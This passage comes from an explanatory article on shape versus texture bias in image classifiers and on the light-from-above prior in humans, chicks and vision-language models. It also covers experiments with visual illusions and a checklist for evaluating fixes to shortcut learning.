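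A prompt can't restore information that the image encoder has discarded, and its effect ends when someone asks a differently worded question. Prompting is therefore most useful as a quick test. If asking for the shape corrects a VLM's errors, the model had the information but did not use it in its answers. If it doesn't, the developer may need another encoder or further training.

### Whether a higher shape bias helps

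Raising shape bias would be a sensible goal if networks with more of it also handled new kinds of images better. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this in 2024 with 48 ResNet-50s. All had the same design and learned only from ImageNet, but their training differed in augmentation, objective and other details. The researchers tested them on four kinds of images:

- ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet
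- photographs with noise, blur and other damage, and naturally difficult ones
- sketches, paintings, cartoons and stylised pictures
- adversarial images, like those used in adversarial training

Higher shape bias was strongly correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, it was correlated with better results only on sketches and other artistic pictures, and that correlation was moderate. Adversarially trained networks did best on artistic and adversarial images when they relied about equally on shape and texture, with a shape bias of about 0.5.

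Other differences between human and machine vision explained generalisation no better. Networks that depended more on coarse detail tended to resist adversarial images, but this dependence was linked to little else. Networks with some ability to use very fine detail, which people hardly notice, tended to do better on everything except adversarial images, though beyond a certain point more of this ability brought no further gain. The researchers conclude that no single bias they tested accounts for how well a network generalises.

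These are correlations between finished networks, so they can't show what would happen if a developer changed only one network's shape bias. The adversarially trained networks were also very similar to one another, which may exaggerate the patterns among them.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, changed the training directly. They trained ResNet18s on 20 ImageNet classes, adding either stylised pictures or edge maps, which keep the outlines and remove the texture. They also tried randomising the average and spread of the network's internal responses, which carry much of a picture's style. Out of 400 cue-conflict images, the networks named the shape this often:

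| Training | Shape answers | With randomised style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 86 |
| Stylised pictures, then ordinary ones added | 144 | 156 |
| Edge maps, then ordinary photographs added | 155 | 193 |

Training on stylised pictures made the network considerably more resistant to noise and blur, but training on edge maps did not. If shape bias were the source of the protection, edge maps should have helped at least as much. The researchers then made stylised edge maps, which gave the highest shape bias of all. Blending the original photographs back into them gave the best resistance to damage but greatly reduced shape bias. This is good evidence that stylised training helps by exposing the network to more varied pictures, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

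They also took a CNN trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift its internal responses. Doing this with stylised pictures considerably raised its shape bias, and using damaged pictures instead considerably improved its resistance to damage. The network must already have learned features suited to both tasks but given them little weight. This fits the finding by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith that shape information can be recovered from inside texture-biased networks.

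Raising shape bias may help a model that will be used on sketches. For a model that will be used with noisy cameras, training on varied and corrupted images would be a better remedy. Raising shape bias may do harm on satellite images of fields, where texture is the right cue.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Photographs often contain several shortcuts, and a remedy for one can make some errors more common. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023, because the network seemed to depend more on a second shortcut once they had suppressed the first. Alavi (2026) uses a simple mathematical model in *Peel, Don't Whack* to show that the errors can increase even if the network's dependence on the second shortcut stays the same.

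In this model, each cue adds its weight to the correct answer when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it disagrees. The network is right if the total is above zero. A cue that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images gets the weight

ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose a factory's classifier can use shape, texture and light, which agree with the label in about 88%, 95% and 82% of its training photographs. Their weights are roughly 2, 3 and 1.5. These are the totals for test photographs in which the shape is correct:

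| Test photographs | No remedy | Light no longer predicts the label | Texture no longer predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture and light both agree | 6.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Only texture disagrees | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Only light disagrees | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Both disagree | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Removing the light shortcut makes the network fail whenever the texture is misleading, because texture keeps its weight and shape alone doesn't outweigh it. Removing the texture shortcut instead makes the network classify all four groups correctly, although it still uses light. In this model, a developer only needs to remove shortcuts, strongest first, until shape outweighs the rest. Removing them in this order never worsens the worst group's result, though it may worsen another group's.

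Remedies that edit photographs carry a further risk, because an editing program may change the object but leave its label unchanged. In the example, once the developer has dealt with texture, up to about 8% of the edits can damage the object before some group fails, according to Alavi's formula. If the developer also deals with light, the limit rises to 50%. But when the remaining shortcuts agree with the label in every training image, a single bad edit can make a group fail. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the network had fitted it.

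Because real networks are more complicated than a sum of weights, Alavi trained ResNet-18s to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, and Alavi tested all 16 combinations of treated and untreated shortcuts. As predicted, results got worse for some groups while those for the worst group held steady or improved. A tester can use the same design with texture and lighting if someone has first identified the shortcuts.

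### A before-and-after checklist

1. **Before training, write down the fault and the acceptable cost.** For example, the remedy should halve the errors on rivets lit from below and lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than one point.
2. **Fix the tests.** Use the same images, permitted labels and scoring rule for both versions of the model, and keep the test photographs out of training.
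3. **Train a fair control.** Give it as many training steps and as much variety as the remedied model, but leave the shortcut in place. Train each version several times.
4. **Count shape and texture answers separately.** Check that the model names the shape more often, not only the texture less often.
5. **Remove each cue and test each cue alone.** Compare the accuracy that remains with that of the control.
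6. **Use a test that doesn't resemble the remedy.** After stylised training, for instance, include conflicting images made without style transfer.
7. **Compare every combination of known shortcuts.** Report the accuracy of each group before and after.
8. **Inspect a random sample of edited training images.** Count those in which the edit changed the object, and discard the editing method if there are too many.
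9. **Test on the images the model will meet.** Use photographs from a new camera, site or lighting arrangement, and keep the remedy only if the original fault has become less common there.

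## Comparing learned priors with inherited ones

A developer who suspects that a network learned an assumption from its training photographs can change the photographs and train a new network. Researchers can't do this with an adult, whose assumptions may come from evolution, visual experience, or both. They can come closer with chicks, which can walk soon after hatching, because they can control everything a chick sees from its first day.

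Chicks have some visual preferences before they have seen anything. *In paired preference tests, domestic chicks innately choose the colour green* reports that newly hatched chicks, incubated entirely in the dark, chose green over red, and the shape of a frog over a sphere when both were green. Testing whether chicks also inherit an assumption about light requires a different experiment.

### Chickens reared with light from below

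In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens he had reared in cages lit from below still behaved as though light came from overhead. If chickens learned where light comes from, these should have expected it to come from the floor. Colombo recounts the experiment in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (2017).

This is good evidence that chickens don't need to see overhead light to expect it, but rearing could still affect how strongly they expect it. Suppose chickens reared under a ceiling lamp treat a top-bright disk as a bump in 90% of trials, and chickens reared over a floor lamp do so in 65%. Both groups expect light from above, but the floor lamp has weakened the expectation considerably. A researcher therefore has to measure both the strength and the direction of the prior in each group.

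Other young animals also use shading. *Effectiveness of shading and linear perspective cues in eliciting three-dimensional perception*, a study of dogs, cites earlier findings that human infants can detect shapes from shading alone at four months and that chimpanzees see depth in shading at ten months. But an animal can use shading without assuming that light comes from above, and a four-month-old has already had months of experience with overhead light.

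Colombo describes a study by Thomas and colleagues in which children aged 4 to 12 judged whether a shaded ring, like a Polo mint, was raised or hollow. Younger children relied more on the prior that things bulge outwards, and the prior that light comes from overhead gained more weight only around puberty. Thomas and colleagues suggest this is because children judge shading relative to their own bodies until about the age of seven, and before a child can walk, light doesn't come from a consistent direction relative to the body.

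Colombo counts this as evidence that the light prior doesn't develop rigidly. But a change with age can happen without learning, as when adult teeth grow in. A better test would compare children of the same age who had started walking at different times, because their experience would differ.

### Retraining adults by touch

*Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) shows that feeling the shapes they see can change the direction adults assume light comes from. Participants first judged whether shaded shapes were bumps or dents, and their answers fitted light from roughly overhead. They then judged shapes that appeared to be lit from the side, and after each answer they felt a shape that matched that lighting. When they judged the first set again, the light direction they assumed had moved towards the side, so they saw some of the same pictures differently.

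The change also carried over to a second task, in which participants judged which of two sides of an object was lighter. If they had only memorised which pictures to call bumps, their answers about lightness should have stayed the same.

However, touch can alter what people see without changing a prior. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* tested how people judge shape from texture. Touch had large effects on the shape people saw, but these were temporary and limited to the region near the touch. The researchers think participants trusted touch more than sight where touch was more reliable. That explanation fits Adams and colleagues' results less well, because their effect appeared in judgements made after the training and in a different task.

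It's less clear whether the participants applied the new assumption outside the laboratory. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, distinguish structural expectations, which affect everything a person sees, from contextual ones, which apply only in certain situations. On their account, someone can learn that light comes from an unusual direction in one environment and still expect overhead light elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues mention a later experiment by Adams's group that supports this, in which people learned two light directions for two contexts and switched between them. The original training may therefore have taught participants an exception for the laboratory without changing their general assumption. Testing the same people in another room with different shapes would help show whether it did.

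### Learning a new light from a short video

People can learn about unfamiliar lighting even faster, and without touch. In *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue*, Harding, Harris and Bloj (2012) showed people a computer-rendered card with two colours, folded either outwards like a roof or inwards like the corner of a room. Participants looked with one eye through a tube that hid the card's edges, so only gradual changes in brightness and colour revealed the fold. The fold was vertical and the shading ran mostly sideways, so assuming that light comes from above would have helped little. Participants reported the angle by adjusting two lines on another screen.

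Most groups first watched a short video of the card. The researchers then tested whether each person could reliably tell roofs from corners:

| What the video showed | People who could tell them apart |
|---|---|
| No video | 0 of 4 |
| Outline only | 1 of 4 |
| Outline and correct shading | 4 of 6 |
| Outline, with each side in its average colour | 3 of 4 |
| Outline, with the shading of the opposite fold | 3 of 4 |

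The groups are too small to rank the videos. But 10 of the 14 people whose video contained some information about light succeeded, compared with 1 of the other 8. If that information made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The last video tested whether people had merely memorised which shading went with which fold. If so, they should have called roofs corners and corners roofs, but only one of the four did. Harding and colleagues conclude that the others had learned about the position of the light and the surface of the card.

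One difficulty with this explanation is that swapping the shading of a roof and a corner has nearly the same effect as moving the lamp to the other side, as with the bump and the dent. Someone who worked out the lamp's position from the mismatched video should have put it on the wrong side and reversed their answers. Light that bounces between the two sides of a corner may have revealed the correct shape, since a roof has no such reflections. The result is evidence against memorisation in three people, but it doesn't establish what they learned instead.

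### Two meanings of "innate"

Researchers often cite the light-from-above prior as an innate assumption, but Colombo argues that they confuse two questions. One is whether the prior is developmentally rigid, meaning it develops in much the same way across a range of environments. The other is whether it is psychologically primitive, meaning cognitive science can't explain how anyone acquires it. If people can learn the prior, for instance, it isn't primitive.

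A trait can be rigid without being primitive. Children everywhere may learn that unsupported objects fall, and this expectation would look rigid because gravity is the same everywhere. An animal could also start life with a primitive assumption that experience later changes.

Hershberger's experiment is relevant to whether the prior is rigid, because he changed the environment in which the chickens developed. Colombo thinks that evidence from people outweighs it, citing the changes during childhood, the retraining by touch and the finding by Morgenstern and colleagues that faint lighting cues override the prior. But the people retrained by touch were already adults. The effect of faint cues shows that the prior is weak, and people could inherit a weak prior as easily as a strong one. None of the evidence from people shows what would happen to the prior in a child who grew up with light from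 below.

On primitiveness, Colombo first points out that people use the prior for several tasks, including visual search and judging shape and surface colour, which suggests that it isn't narrow, specialised knowledge. This is weak support, since a built-in fact about light could also help with all of those tasks. Colombo's better argument is that a learner can acquire the prior from a more general assumption that isn't about overhead light.

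Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely theories. According to one, all rooms are lit from the same direction, either above or below. According to the other, each room's direction is a separate coin toss. The learner then visits five rooms, all lit from above. The first theory gives this a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/32, so the first is now 16 times as likely as the second. The probability that the sixth room is lit from above is

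(16/17 × 1) + (1/17 × 1/2) = 0.97

Before the first room it was 0.5. The learner now has a strong light-from-above prior, although neither theory favoured above over below.

Han and colleagues' diffusion model also favoured overhead light after training on images in which most of the light came from above. Such results are evidence against the claim that the prior must be built in, but they don't show that people learn it this way. Hershberger's chickens appear to have acquired the prior without seeing the examples needed to learn it.

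### What a moving body sees and a photograph leaves out

A network trained on photographs learns from scenes that somebody chose to record, usually with the camera upright and the subject well lit. A person also sees objects in poor light, with their head tilted, and while walking around them or picking them up.

For some priors, photographs seem to be a good substitute. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment in which people judged the angles of blurry or otherwise uncertain lines and were biased towards horizontal and vertical. The researchers inferred a prior from people's answers and found that it matched the distribution of edge angles in a collection of photographs.

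Other priors depend on movement. As you walk forwards, the scene at the edges of your vision streams outwards. In another experiment that Seriès and Seitz describe, people often saw stationary objects at the edge of vision as moving outwards, and saw objects moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second as stationary. A network could learn this assumption from video from a camera on a moving head, but hardly from still photographs.

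Many developers also change the statistics of the photographs by randomly flipping each training picture left to right half the time. If light came from the left in 60% of the originals, it would come from the left in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the pictures after flipping. A network trained this way can't learn the leftward bias that people show in bump-or-dent tests, even if the original photographs were lit more often from the left.

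### Revising the prior, carrying it over and overriding it

Two viewers can start with the same prior but revise it at very different speeds. Suppose each keeps a tally of the light directions seen so far, and the odds of overhead light are

(a + A) / (b + B)

where a and b are the past counts of light from above and below, and A and B are the new ones. One viewer starts with counts of 30 and 10, the other with 3,000 and 1,000, so both begin with odds of 3 to 1. After 40 new scenes lit from below, the first viewer's odds fall to 30/50, which now favours light from below. The second viewer's odds are 3,000/1,040, or still almost 3 to 1. A test before the new scenes can't tell these viewers apart, so a fair comparison has to give people and models the same new experience and then test them again.

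A classifier in use doesn't normally update its weights, so its prior stays fixed until someone retrains it. How fast the prior changes during retraining depends partly on the learning rate the developer sets. A VLM can also use examples in its prompt without changing its weights. A tester could repeat Harding and colleagues' experiment by giving a VLM a few labelled pictures of the folded card, then new ones without an outline. The version with mismatched shading would show whether the VLM was only copying the pairing from the examples.

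When Adams and colleagues retrained people's judgments of shape, their judgments of lightness changed too. Similarly, eccNET learned its features from classification, but rotating the training photographs changed which disks it found quickly in visual search. VLMs don't always answer related questions consistently, however. Qwen3.8 sometimes reported that two objects differed in both gloss and metallic appearance but were made of the same material. A tester who retrains a VLM to expect light from the side should therefore also ask it about shadows and lightness.

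When a cue contradicts the prior, people readily follow the cue, even when it is barely visible, as in Morgenstern and colleagues' experiment. Most of the VLMs that Morita and colleagues tested kept to one shadow direction. This looks like a much stronger prior, but it may only be a preference for one word.

VLMs can also receive evidence against a lighting prior as text. People use knowledge of the light's position too, as when they interpreted a muffin pan according to where they remembered the lamp to be. Testers should present the light's direction in the picture and in the prompt separately, because a model may follow a sentence about a lamp but ignore a shadow.

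### Giving chicks and networks the same visual world

Comparing a person with a network trained on web photographs mixes up differences in the learner with differences in what it has seen. Rearing chicks in a controlled environment can separate the two. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes a method in which eggs hatch in darkness and each chick then lives alone in a chamber 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Two opposite walls are screens that show virtual objects. The chamber contains no solid objects, and its matt walls and floor reduce stray reflections.

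*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments of this kind. Each chick grew up with one virtual object, shown with or without surfaces, while a computer recorded its behaviour around the clock for up to two weeks. The object rotated 60 degrees in the first experiment and a full circle in the second. The third experiment used new, flat shapes. In all three, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

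VGG-19 also did badly on line drawings, but this doesn't make it similar to a chick, because it had trained on a huge collection of photographs and each chick had seen one object. For a fair comparison, a researcher can render what a chick would see from many places in the chamber, train a network on those pictures alone, and give the network and the chicks the same test.

The same method could test expectations about light. The researcher could show chicks and networks only virtual objects lit from below, then test both on ambiguous shapes. Hershberger's result suggests that the chicks would still expect light from above. If a network expected light from below after the same experience, the difference would have to come from what each learner started with or from how it learns. If the chicks also expected light from below, that would count against an inherited prior, at least for objects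 on a screen.

Another approach is to imitate how an infant's sight develops. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, and the networks relied strongly on shape. But Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had already raised shape bias by blurring and recolouring pictures at random. To find out whether the developmental order matters, a researcher could train a control network on the same altered pictures in shuffled order.

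Video from a child's own viewpoint is even closer to real experience. Tartaglini and colleagues tested a CNN trained on such video, and it mostly chose shape over texture. But so did vision transformers trained on ordinary images and even an untrained ResNet50, so the child's viewpoint may not be the reason.

### Naming new objects by shape

Children's preference for shape appears when they learn words. Landau, Smith and Jones showed in 1988 that shape guides children's use of a new name more than size or texture does. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested whether VLMs do something similar. They compared five VLMs with 30 adults, so their results are only indirect evidence about the children's bias.

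The researchers used image generators to make 90 objects. Thirty were familiar, 30 combined known things, such as a boar and a toaster, and 30 were entirely new. They gave each object an invented name. An image editor then altered the object in up to 20 steps, for example by bending its shape, removing parts or changing its texture. People and VLMs saw the original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name.

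Structural changes, such as removing or adding parts or deforming the shape, lowered both groups' ratings more than changes to texture or colour did. But the VLMs extended names much too widely. By the tenth step of removing parts or bending the shape, people's average ratings had fallen below 3, while most VLMs still gave ratings between 4 and 6. At the last step, people rated new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the VLMs' ratings hardly depended on familiarity.

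Qwen2-VL's high ratings came partly from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues gave the vision-language model pairs of completely different objects, it still rated a shared name at 6 in 30% of cases. A tester should include such pairs before interpreting a high rating as generalisation.

The preference for shape is also less certain than the ratings suggest, because the shape and texture steps differ in strength. The editor made each shape change to its own previous output, so the changes accumulated, while the researchers changed texture by blending gradually from the original to one new surface. Twenty shape steps may therefore change an object far more than twenty texture steps. The same problem affected comparisons between shuffled and filtered photographs. Tür and colleagues also checked 100 of the more complex edits by hand and found that 18 were noisy or otherwise unsuitable.

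A vision-language model could learn to name things by shape from the way people use words in its training text, even if its image encoder favoured texture. Children also hear adults naming things, so learning a shape bias from language would not by itself set the model apart from them. Researchers could compare networks trained on the same pictures with and without captions to find out how much of the bias comes from language.

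### Why a shared illusion need not come from a shared prior

People's illusions often come from their assumptions, but a model with the same illusion may not have the same assumption. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, found a case in which the error seems to arise after the model has measured the picture correctly.

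The picture shows a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but most people choose a lower one. This fits an older finding that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are. The researchers asked for the dot's position counted from the top and, separately, from the bottom. They combined the answers into an error score that ranges from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom one.

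| | Average error score |
|---|---|
| 131 people | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 7.78 |

The similarity to people is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct dot is always at the top of the column and so every wrong answer is too low. Choosing dots at random, or always naming the middle dot, would give an average score of 5, which is very close to the scores of three of the five models. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that future pictures should put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

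Their analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-32B is more informative. They trained linear models to predict the line's angle and the correct dot from the output of its image encoder. The dot predictions were off by 0.71 dots on average, while Qwen's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 from the bottom. The encoder kept accurate information about the line, so the error probably arose later in the model.

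To find out where Qwen went wrong, the researchers estimated which digit it would give at each of the 64 layers of its language model. When its answer began "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, became the most likely in the middle layers, with a probability of 0.40 to 0.50. In the last third of the layers, other digits replaced it, and the final answers centred on 5. Naming the illusion, telling Qwen to ignore prior knowledge and asking it to reason step by step made no difference. Only information about the answer changed its choice, and stating the correct answer brought its average answer to 1.35.

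The late layers may therefore have overwritten a correct answer. But the digit 1 also became likely in the middle layers when the sentence began "The topmost dot is the", which requires no judgement about the line. It might have become likely because of its association with the top of the column or the start of counting. The evidence that the error arises after the encoder is stronger than the evidence that the middle layers had solved the problem.

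Watanabe and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn this bias from text and labels in which people describe what they see. If so, Qwen gives a human-like answer without the distortion of angle that may cause the human one. The internal analysis covers only Qwen, so other VLMs may make the error differently.

A model can also repeat what it has learned about a famous illusion. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawing of two arcs that resembles a known illusion of length, except that one arc really is longer. GPT-4o and a Qwen model treated the real difference as an illusion. Yang and colleagues also report that classifiers trained only on photographs, without text, sometimes respond to illusions of brightness and size as people do. Language therefore can't be the source of every illusion that models share with people.

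Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, separated a model's recognition of a figure from the picture's effect on its answer. He made new drawings of 25 illusions, each with a reversed and a control version. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrow-like fins make one of two equal lines look longer. Reversing the fins should switch the answer, and removing them should make the lines look equal, so a model that always says "top" can't pass.

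When asked how the picture looked, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with extended thinking allowed, chose the side that the illusion predicts in 85% of the answers that named a side, even after the prompt stated that the two lines were equal. When asked which line was actually longer, it almost never gave the illusory answer, so it evidently had the correct information. Watanabe's results can't show whether this is like human perception or whether Claude has learned how people describe such pictures.

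For five illusions, at least some of the models answered from recognition alone. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched disks make people see a triangle that isn't there. The triangle disappears when the notches are turned outwards, but the Claude models still reported one in at least 90% of answers.

The same controls would help test for the light-from-above prior. A tester could show a VLM newly drawn shaded disks, turn them upside down, and include flat disks that look similar but shouldn't appear raised or hollow. If the answers followed the shading, the tester could then check whether the image encoder's output already favours one shape. A preference that appeared only in the late language layers might come from text about the famous disks, which often mentions that people assume light from above.
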